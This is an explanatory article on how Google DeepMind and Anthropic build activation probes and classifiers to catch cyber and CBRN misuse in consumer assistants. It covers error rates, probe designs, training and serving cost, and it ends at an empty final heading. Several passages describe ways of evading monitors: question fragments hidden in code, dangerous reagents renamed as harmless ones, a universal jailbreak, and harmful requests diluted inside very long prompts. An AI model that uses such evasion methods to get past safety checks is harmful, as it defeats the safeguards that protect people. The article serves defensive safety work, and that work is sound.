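# Putting misuse-detection probes into a consumer AI assistant: engineering, false alarms, monitoring and reporting

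## What is a misuse probe, and why put one in a consumer assistant?

A misuse-detection probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal computations to flag requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Consumer assistants such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude answer anyone who signs up, including the few people who want to break into a network or make a toxin. Their developers train them to refuse such requests and run separate systems to catch those that get past the training. Often the separate system is a second language model that reads the conversation. A probe does a similar job with much less computing because it works on numbers that the assistant has already produced. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a paper on making probes good enough for a product with real users.

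### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates every list using the tokens before it. The list a layer produces for a token is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activations to choose the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

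Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, but the list as a whole carries a good deal of information about the text. A linear probe is the simplest tool for getting some of it out. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, recount, the tool began as a diagnostic one: researchers used it to find out what information sits where inside a model. For misuse detection, the probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

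p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 0.5, −1 and 2, with weights 1, 0.5 and 1.5 and a constant of −2. The weighted sum is 3, adding the constant gives 1, and the sigmoid turns 1 into about 0.73. The developer also sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts. The system would flag this request at a threshold of 0.7 but let it through at 0.9.

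To set the weights, developers run prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the assistant, save the activations, and adjust w and b until harmful prompts tend to score high and harmless ones low. The assistant itself does not change. Kramár and colleagues take the activations from one layer in the middle of the model, while Anthropic's 2026 system joins those from all layers into one very long list. A prompt has many tokens and so yields many scores. The simplest way to combine them is to take the average, but this works badly on long prompts, where one harmful sentence among thousands of harmless ones can have little effect on the result.

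Training a probe finds a direction in a space of numbers that separates one set of labelled examples from another. Whether the same direction separates future traffic has to be tested. Anthropic's blog post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares what a probe picks up to Claude's "gut intuitions", which is a stronger description than the mathematics supports.

### Two error rates

A probe can flag a harmless request or miss a harmful one. In an invented test with 1,000 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones, a probe that flags 4 of the harmless requests has a false positive rate of 0.4%. If it misses 10 of the harmful ones, its false negative rate is 20%. Raising the threshold for flagging might cut the false alarms to 1 but increase the misses to 20, giving rates of 0.1% and 40%. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so the developer needs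 a better probe to reduce both.

The false positive rate matters far more in live traffic than in the test. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, and a probe with a 0.4% false positive rate and a 20% miss rate catches 80 of them while flagging about 4,000 harmless requests. Roughly 98% of the requests it flags are harmless. A developer with a large public product therefore wants a false positive rate far below 1%, without missing most harmful requests.

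### Why refusal training is not enough

A jailbreak is an input built to draw a forbidden answer out of a model that its developer has trained to refuse. Some use crude methods, such as the very long prompts and strange capitalisation mentioned in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing its first classifier system for blocking jailbreaks. In the research paper behind the post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much refusal training achieves on its own. They wrote thousands of jailbreaks around ten questions about chemical weapons and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and adding separate classifiers on its inputs and outputs raised that to more than 95%.

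The 86% success rate overstates how often a casual attacker would succeed, because the researchers excluded prompts that failed even against a model with no refusal training. Refusal training also did little against attacks sampled from the paper's human testing, lowering their success rate only from about 16% to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

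A separate detector is also practical because the developer can retrain it when a new attack turns up and leave the assistant alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues argue in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, that training the assistant itself to report misuse while it answers would risk side effects on its performance, be harder to patch, and complicate an already complicated training process.

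### Watching the question, watching the answer

Input monitoring examines the prompt and can stop a request before any of the answer appears. Output monitoring examines the answer as the model writes it. Because assistants show text as they generate it, an output monitor must repeatedly check an unfinished answer, and it cannot take back what the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues tested their system on 10,000 answers to jailbreaks. It blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases the text output before the block was already harmful.

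Attackers can evade a monitor that reads only the prompt or only the answer. They can scatter fragments of a question through computer code and tell the model to reassemble them, so that the prompt looks innocent. They can also have the model call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which disguises the answer from a monitor that hasn't seen the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both tricks, which human testers had used against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that led to it.

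### The external classifier and its price

The main alternative to a probe is an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the text and judges whether it is harmful. It can be very accurate, but it has to process the whole conversation from scratch. Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the assistant could double the cost of running the assistant.

The *Constitutional Classifiers* system of January 2025 is the best documented early example, though it did not use probes. It is named after its "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. For example, the list allows explanations of school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic used language models to generate large numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and answers based on the list, then varied them through translation, paraphrase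 and known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic fine-tuned two classifiers on this data. One classified the prompt, and the other scored the answer token by token and cut it off once the score passed a threshold.

The paper reports that the classifiers increased the computing needed to serve the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Both figures are for a version that guarded only against chemical weapons, with classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected. The researchers estimated the added computing from 1,000 real exchanges, using Anthropic's public prices for the classifiers' tokens. The average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Nearly all the text the classifiers read was therefore prompts, so a monitor that needs little computing to read prompts removes most of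 the increase.

The refusal figure is uncertain because it comes from 5,000 conversations, so a rise of 0.38 points amounts to about 19 of them, and Anthropic reported in its post that the increase was not statistically significant. The rate also depends on how wide a range of topics the system guards. A version covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons wrongly flagged about 1.74% of production traffic. The prototype that withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks by paid testers refused about 44% of traffic, too much for a commercial product. The best evidence of robustness and the best evidence of a low refusal rate therefore come from different versions. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to break its safeguards, again on chemical weapons. One entrant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy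 that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

Sharma and colleagues presented a 23.7% increase in computing and a 0.38-point increase in refusals as compatible with deployment. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Sharma co-wrote, describes the same two figures as having "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The later judgement is easier to defend, because the safeguard adds close to a quarter more computing to every conversation when almost none need it, and 0.38 points means 3,800 extra refusals in every million conversations. However, the 0.38-point increase should not be treated as inherent to the design. The 2026 paper reports a production refusal rate of 0.073% for its own system with separate input and output classifiers, which suggests that the earlier number was a loose estimate or specific to one version.

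### Why a probe costs almost nothing

To answer, the assistant must compute an activation for every token at every layer. In its post on the newer system, Anthropic describes these activations as normally "used, then discarded". A probe reads them before they are discarded. Because the much larger model has already done the work of interpreting the text, the probe only adds the computation of a weighted sum.

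Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma 3, Google's family of openly released models. They count 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each in the 27-billion-parameter version. A probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter Gemma as an external classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

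A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a developer who replaces the assistant needs a new probe. An external classifier reads plain text and can be moved from one assistant to another. Running a probe also requires access to the model's internals. Neither restriction is much of an obstacle for a company protecting its own product.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how well probes detect misuse. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons, and compared them with stand-alone classifiers of several sizes. The better probes performed better than a classifier that needs 2% of the guarded model's computing, but worse than one that needs 9%. These probes need an estimated 0.1% to 3%, depending on the design, though the lower figure is only illustrative because Anthropic kept the details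 of the model confidential. A probe that simply averaged over the prompt did worse than the smallest classifier in the comparison. The researchers also retrained only the last layer of the guarded model as a detector. It did better than any probe and roughly matched a classifier that needs 25% of the model's computing, while using an illustrative 4.25%.

These results all concern prompts, and nobody had attacked the probes directly. The human-written jailbreaks in the test came from people trying to defeat a different system. According to the study, its probes might do relatively worse against someone targeting them.

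### From the laboratory to Gemini and Claude

The two January 2026 papers address real use. Kramár and colleagues built probes that check prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. They leave checking the model's outputs to future work. They write that their findings have informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini, but give few details.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards against CBRN weapons. Its probe monitors the exchange while Claude is answering and passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them.

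Results for cyberattacks and chemical weapons do not fully carry over from one to the other. Kramár and colleagues regard cyberattacks as an especially hard case because a harmful request can look almost the same as one from a defender checking a company's own software, and not very different from everyday programming, a common use of assistants. For chemical weapons, the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones are questions about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false alarms on those questions than in general traffic.

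The division between the companies doesn't hold for later products either. Anthropic added probes for cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cyber Security News reported that there were six. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected the new safeguards, which include blocking traffic it identifies as malicious, to cause friction for legitimate security researchers.

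## How is a probe trained to work on real product traffic?

A probe learns from a few thousand labelled examples, but the messages it then has to score may look quite different. A user might paste in an entire codebase, or steer a conversation towards an attack over several messages. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and live data a distribution shift. For the Gemini probes, the worst mismatch was length. Kramár and colleagues found that designs that worked on short prompts missed most attacks hidden in very long ones. They got most of the improvement by changing how a probe combines the scores of a prompt's tokens.

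### The Gemini training and test data

The researchers trained their probes on 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short requests for help with cyberattacks, 1,206 short prompts on ordinary subjects, and 41 conversations that build up to an attack. Their overview of the data says the training material also included hard negatives, which are harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. The breakdown of the 3,175 prompts doesn't list any, so it is unclear how many they used.

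The probes read only the model's middle layer and the training prompts were short, so all the activations fit in memory at once. Each of the 1,000 training steps could therefore use every example.

The researchers divided their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing the threshold, and a test set, with no prompt in more than one set. They also took the ordinary training prompts from one Google product and the ordinary test prompts from another. The ordinary validation prompts had nothing to do with coding, while the ordinary test prompts were all about coding.

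Security experts wrote hard negatives for the test, which are harmless requests that resemble misuse, such as a question about how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Other tests used conversations that begin innocently and turn into attacks, along with similar conversations that stay harmless. The researchers also applied published jailbreak techniques to the test attacks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to work attacks into stories.

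To make long prompts, the researchers took a coding request, had Gemini recall related software projects from GitHub, and added the code until the prompt was close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last project. This tests only short requests attached to a large amount of code, and results might differ for a months-long chat. The researchers left long prompts out of both the training and validation sets, so the thresholds also came from short prompts.

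### From many token scores to one

Written out, the average of a linear probe's token scores is:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation for token j, and Σⱼ means the sum over all tokens. The system then adds the constant and applies the sigmoid, as before.

Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that score +8 each, every other token scores −1, and the constant is zero. In a 100-token prompt, the average score is 3.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.97. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.9995, which becomes about 0.27. A harmless prompt would average −1, which also becomes about 0.27. Lowering the threshold would not help, because harmless prompts are likely to differ from one another by much more than 0.0005. The harmful passage would have to be 100,000 tokens long to bring the longer prompt's average up to zero.

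An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which produces a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. It then calculates:

score = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) (vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) ]

The list v determines a token's score, and the list q determines how much that score counts. Each pair of lists is a "head", numbered h, and a probe can have several heads that detect different things. The Gemini probes have ten heads by default.

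Attention helps a probe pick out harmful tokens, but it can still fail on very long prompts. Suppose a one-head probe has learned to give each harmful token in the example 100 times the weight of a harmless one. In a 500-token prompt, the 50 harmful tokens carry 92% of the total weight and the score is about 7.3. In a 900,000-token prompt, they carry about 0.6% and the score falls to −0.95. Training on short prompts didn't teach the probe a stronger preference because this one was already enough to classify them correctly.

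Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design avoids this dilution by using only the highest-scoring token for each head:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

In the one-head example, the maximum is 8 whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 900,000. However, a harmless token that scores high can also set the maximum. Adding tokens to a prompt can raise its maximum but never lower it, so false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer.

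Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that a harmless prompt of n tokens contains at least one such token is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, or about 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens in real text are related, so the exact figures would differ, but a threshold that works well on short prompts can still be far too low for long ones.

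The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It calculates an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and then takes the highest of these averages. For one head, the average for the window ending at token t is:

v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight. The head's score is the largest v̄ₜ in the prompt. With equal weights, one stray token scoring +8 among nine scoring −1 gives a harmless average of −0.1. The 50-token passage fills a whole window, so its average is still 8.

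### Results on long prompts

The table shows error rates from the Gemini study. A probe has to do well in both of the first two columns, because it could avoid misses by flagging everything.

| Probe design | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks in stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
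| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 44.78% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 38.52% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| AlphaEvolve, final design | 4.76% | 1.72% | 32.05% | 27.61% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |

The two averaging designs fail, as expected from the arithmetic. The plain attention probe missed only 9.98% of short attacks but 87.88% of long ones. It also flagged none of the 812 harmless long prompts, which contradicts Kramár and colleagues' claim that attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that it fires on ordinary prompts. The results are consistent with their stated reason for replacing the probe, which is that a long prompt dilutes the signal.

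MultiMax, by contrast, raises too many false alarms. The 20-head version caught every long attack but also flagged 667 of the 812 harmless prompts (82.14%). The standard version flagged 7.76%, still too many for a public product. MultiMax results also varied a good deal between training runs.

The moving-average design comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. They kept the linear probe but took a running average of its scores, with the newest token counting for half, and used the highest value of that average. This smooths the scores very little, because the last three tokens supply 87.5% of the weight. The design caught nearly all the long attacks on Gemini, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

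The researchers selected the maximum of rolling means for further experiments because it missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long prompts. It flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts, so the problem with long prompts may not be fully solved. Long prompts are also hard for language models used as classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted to look for cyber misuse, missed 55.41% of the long attacks.

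### Long training prompts, random seeds and automated search

A more obvious remedy is to include long prompts in the training data. Kramár and colleagues tried this with an attention probe, and the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.88% to 1.34%. But training cost 22 times as much. The activations for million-token prompts don't all fit in the accelerators' memory at once, so the researchers had to build a system to move them in and out during training.

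The overall test error used to compare designs counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The attention probe trained on long prompts scored 2.38%, against 2.64% for the selected probe, which was trained only on short ones. A 22-fold increase might be acceptable for a single training run of such a small classifier, but it is much harder to accept for a developer who tests many designs and has to train a new probe whenever the assistant changes.

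A probe's training starts from random weights, and the random seed that sets them affects the probe's quality. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on the validation set. This lowered the overall test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the median gain across designs was only 0.3 points. By comparison, switching from the linear average to the best design lowered the error by almost four points. The seed that did best on the test set was often much better than the chosen one, which suggests that a validation set closer to real traffic would help pick a better seed.

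The researchers also automated the search for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the highest-scoring versions. Starting from a simple attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. Early on, it found MultiMax with extra weights for combining the heads. Its final design uses both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the prompt, and it scales the features up or down with learned "gates".

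Kramár and colleagues report that the search closed about half the gap in test error between the original attention probe and a perfect one. In the main comparison, however, the final design closed less than a third of the gap, with an overall error of 2.53% against 3.53% for the plain attention probe. They acknowledge the shortfall and think that part of the apparent progress during the search came from lucky random seeds.

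The search also had an advantage on long prompts. AlphaEvolve's candidates trained only on short prompts, but their scores included errors on some long ones, so the search favoured designs that handled length well. The score needs to be chosen carefully. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreak prompts, the scoring counted a missing response as a success, so the search found some prompts so long that they crashed the servers.

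### How firm is the ranking?

To check whether the differences could be due to chance, the researchers resampled their seeds and counted how often one design beat another. The selected probe beat both linear designs every time and plain attention more than 99.6% of the time. It beat AlphaEvolve's final design 51% of the time, which is about chance. A version of the selected probe that uses MultiMax scoring after training had a slightly lower overall error of 2.50%, but the team did not choose it because its results were much less certain.

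Some of the tests are also small. The false alarm rates on harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1.64 percentage points, which implies a test of about 61 conversations. Almost all the miss rates on long attacks fit a test of 231 prompts, in which case the selected probe missed seven. Tests this small are enough to show that averaging fails, but not to rank designs that differ by a point or two.

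No design was best on every test. The moving-average probe missed 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 26.25% for the selected probe, but it also flagged most harmless security conversations. Each design uses one threshold for all the tests, so a low miss rate on one test may only mean that the probe flags more conversations of every kind.

The linear probes may have been at a disadvantage in training. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on 12 public datasets using the openly released Gemma 2. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a similar probe from earlier work reached 0.944. They attributed the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. If the same settings held back the linear probe on Gemini,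 the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the newer designs on short prompts. Even with better training, a linear probe that averages over a long prompt could still miss a short passage.

Plain attention did about as well as AlphaEvolve's designs on the same public datasets, where training and test examples came from the same sources. Even then, attention is not a safe default. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes that judged model answers did worse than a simple average, especially on long answers. Attention has to learn which tokens matter, and it had few positive examples to learn from. Balancing positive and negative examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

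The Gemini study also leaves open whether reading more layers would help, and whether a probe could stop an answer partway through.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built Anthropic's probe to work on real product traffic. It has to score every token of an unfinished answer, but the training labels only state whether a whole exchange is harmful. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph about how chemical plants work, and then one of them turns to making a weapon. The paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on it, even though nothing in it is harmful.

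The researchers made two changes to the training. They work with logits, which are the scores before the sigmoid. First, they average the logits over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token has little effect:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Second, they count the errors at some positions more than at others. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. At each position the loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Anthropic's version multiplies the loss at position t by a weight:

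wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum in the denominator covers all positions. The constant τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

In an exchange with only three positions, the averaged logits might be −4, −4 and +3, which correspond to probabilities of harm of about 2%, 2% and 95%. The weights are then roughly 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the probe is right to give its harmless opening low scores, and the weighted loss is only 0.06. An unweighted average would be 2.7, and training would push up the scores for the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the +3 is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 3.0 instead of the unweighted 1.0. The weighting therefore adds little loss for low scores before the harmful part, but strongly penalises a confident false alarm, which in use would cut off a legitimate answer.

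After training, Anthropic replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average so that it has to store only one number between tokens. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the activations to disk, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to recompute them during training when the probe reads every layer, because moving the activations of so many layers took longer than generating them again.

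Anthropic tested a version trained on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get information about CBRN weapons. None of these people's exchanges had gone into the training data. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then removed parts of the method:

- Without either the averaging or the weighting, the most attacks succeeded. Each change helped by itself, and the two together did best.
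- With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Every version with fewer layers did worse.
- An averaging window of about 16 tokens worked best, and both much shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through.

The researchers also tried training on the highest score so far in the answer, which is closer to how the probe works in use, but this did worse than the weighted loss. The probe learns only from the single highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult. Introducing the maximum gradually was also worse than the weighted loss.

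The 1.4% may be too low, because the researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe fired at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers it was compared with. The researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so they did not test the probe on prompts as long as those in the Gemini study.

### False alarms from single words

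In a follow-up study, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026), researchers at University College London, Virginia Tech and Anthropic trace the false alarms on scientific text partly to the weighting methods used by both Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Softmax weighting and maximums rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so the name of a dangerous organism may be enough to set off the probe in a legitimate biology discussion. False alarms remained even though Anthropic had already trained on plenty of harmless scientific text.

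One alternative averages the probe's scores over 16-token windows and scores the exchange by the mean of its eight highest windows. During training, it also penalizes uneven high scores in harmless exchanges. The penalty does not apply to harmful exchanges because their evidence may be scattered across the text, and applying it there made detection worse. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the new method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong existing probes did.

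The tests used openly released models, mostly with 8 or 9 billion parameters, rather than Gemini or Claude. On general high-stakes conversations, the advantage over Anthropic's design shrank to about one percentage point or less, measured by a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. A single sentence could still cause a false alarm despite the eight-window requirement, because neighbouring windows overlap and eight of them can fit into 23 tokens. The penalty during training is meant to make such brief spikes in the score less likely.

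### Does the probe recognise misuse or the dataset?

A probe can do well in testing without learning to detect misuse. *False Sense of Security* (2025), as later work summarises it, found that probes for malicious prompts had learned trigger words and instruction patterns, and that they scored above 98% on familiar data but failed on unfamiliar data.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much published results are inflated by testing probes on the same datasets they were trained on. The study used 18 datasets of harmless prompts and attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in documents or web pages to hijack a model. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in the usual kind of test, where it was trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 when a whole dataset was withheld from training and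 used for the test. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the right answer by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. If all the company emails in the training data are harmless, for example, the probe can learn to treat anything formatted as an email as harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset from the model's internal features, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Standard corrections, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap. His probes used only the last token of the user's message, a simpler design than either company's, so the drop may be a different size for Gemini or Claude. His findings still support Kramár and colleagues' decision to take their test data from different sources.

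*Before the Last Token* (2026) describes probes that read only the last token. They caught most harmful requests when these were stated plainly, but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. They also flagged harmless questions on sensitive subjects, so lowering the threshold to catch the disguised requests would have caused even more false alarms.

Adding a short instruction after the user's message, and having the probe read the model's activation at the end of it, can improve detection with little extra compute. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added a question about whether the input contained harmful biological information. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of such an instruction helps. They used three open models and always tested the probe on a dataset that was left out of training. Asking the model to classify the message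 raised AUROC by up to about four points. On the two models with clear gains, asking for a choice between "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean instead did little on Llama but helped somewhat on Gemma.

Naming the real categories helped at the strict thresholds a product has to use. It also helped attention and MultiMax probes, though the best wording depended on the probe design. The third model, Qwen, gained little because its probes already scored close to the maximum.

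## How much computing and delay does a probe add?

A probe needs very little arithmetic, and in published tests on open models a linear probe added less than a millisecond to a request. Fitting it into a fast commercial server is harder, because these servers handle many conversations at once, reuse work from earlier requests and run fixed sequences of GPU operations. A badly placed probe can slow the server down or miss part of the text.

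### From prompt to streamed answer

The server first runs the whole prompt through the model, a stage called prefill. The model processes the prompt's tokens together, layer by layer, and at each layer it saves two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values. These make up the KV cache, which lets the model draw on earlier text without processing it again. At the end of prefill, the model produces the first token of the answer. It then generates the rest one at a time, with a full pass through the layers for each.

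Users can notice both the time to first token, which is the wait before the answer begins, and the time per output token, which determines how fast the rest appears. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured both on open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Under light load and without monitoring, the first token took 12 to 34 milliseconds, and later tokens took about 4.5 milliseconds each on the smallest model. The prompts came from public chat logs and were mostly short. Longer prompts delay the first token more because prefill, the processing of the prompt, takes longer.

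An input probe can run during prefill. The Gemini probes read a middle layer, so the activations they need are ready about halfway through the forward pass, and the score could be ready before the model finishes the remaining layers. A probe that reads all layers has to wait for the last one. In both cases, the server can have the probe's result at about the same time as the first token and refuse before it shows the user any output.

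Servers often process long prompts in chunks, which should favour probes that score a prompt by a maximum rather than an average. More text cannot lower a maximum, so the server could stop partway through a million-token prompt once the score passes the threshold. With an average, the server would have to wait for the end, because later text could bring the score back below the threshold.

An output probe has less time. It gets new activations every few milliseconds and has to score them before the next token arrives. If it takes longer, either the answer slows down or the scores fall further behind the text.

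### Operations per token

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues probably used the wrong dimensions for Gemma 3 when they arrived at 377,000 operations per token. The released 27-billion-parameter model appears to have 62 layers of 5,376 numbers, not 46 of 4,096, which gives:

2 × 62 × 5,376 ≈ 667,000 operations per token

The external classifier then needs about 12,000 times as much computation as the probe instead of 21,000 times, which makes no practical difference. The paper's figure of 8 billion operations for the classifier, about two per parameter, is too low for long conversations because it omits the computation that grows with the length of the text.

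The average exchange in Anthropic's 2025 cost estimate had about 19,900 tokens, counting prompt and answer. A probe that uses 667,000 operations per token would need about 13 billion operations to score the whole exchange, which is fewer than the external classifier would use on the first two tokens.

The Gemini probes read only one layer, but they pass each activation through a small neural network with two layers of width 100. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, chosen here for illustration, the network and ten attention heads would need about 843,000 operations per token, more than the linear probe needs for all 62 layers of Gemma. Even so, Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than one ten-thousandth that of the language models they compared them with. In Anthropic's system, nearly all the added computing comes from the larger classifier, which checks the cases the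 probe sends to it.

### Updating the score without rereading the text

An output probe can't afford to go back over the whole conversation at every token. Anthropic's probe avoids this by replacing the 16-token average from training with an exponential moving average. To keep an exact 16-token average up to date, the server has to store all 16 scores, because the oldest one drops out at each step and the server needs to know how much to subtract. An exponential moving average never drops a score. It gives all the old ones a little less weight each time:

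mₜ = α zₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the newest token's score, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. The previous average, mₜ₋₁, already includes every earlier score with reduced weight, so it is the only number the server has to store. With α = 0.1, a stored average of −2 and a new score of +3 give a new average of 0.3 − 1.8 = −1.5. The server compares each new average with the threshold immediately, so it doesn't have to store the highest value either. Storing sixteen numbers would take hardly any memory, so the main benefit is simpler code.

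An attention probe looks harder to update. Its weights have to add up to 1 over the whole text, so each new token changes all of them. Kramár and colleagues show that two stored numbers per head are enough. For one head, let sⱼ = q · yⱼ set the weight of token j, and let vⱼ = v · yⱼ be its score. After n tokens, the total weight and the weighted average are:

Zₙ = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Aₙ = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) vⱼ / Zₙ

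The sum on top of the second formula equals Zₙ × Aₙ, so the server can recover it from the two stored numbers. When another token arrives, the server adds that token's contribution:

Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + exp(sₙ₊₁)

Aₙ₊₁ = (Zₙ Aₙ + exp(sₙ₊₁) vₙ₊₁) / Zₙ₊₁

Let β = exp(sₙ₊₁) / Zₙ₊₁ be the new token's share of the total weight. The older tokens then have a share of Zₙ / Zₙ₊₁ = 1 − β, and the update becomes:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β (vₙ₊₁ − Aₙ)

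This is an exponential moving average in which α changes from token to token. Suppose two tokens have weights of 1 and 3 and scores of 2 and −2. The total weight is 4 and the average is −1. A third token has a weight of 4 and a score of 5, so the total weight rises to 8, β is 4 / 8 = 0.5, and the new average is −1 + 0.5 × (5 − (−1)) = 2. Calculating the average directly from all three tokens also gives (2 − 6 + 20) / 8 = 2.

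In practice, the server stores the logarithm of Z, because exponentials quickly become too large for a computer's usual number formats. With ℓₙ = log Zₙ and m the larger of ℓₙ and sₙ₊₁, the update is:

ℓₙ₊₁ = m + log(exp(ℓₙ − m) + exp(sₙ₊₁ − m))

β = exp(sₙ₊₁ − ℓₙ₊₁)

Neither exponential in the first line can exceed 1. A ten-head probe carries 20 numbers from one token to the next, however long the text is. The method depends on q staying the same throughout, and it wouldn't work for a probe with several layers of attention. The maximum of rolling means needs slightly more storage because it has to keep the weights and scores from the latest ten-token window, along with the highest average so far.

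### When the verdict comes too late

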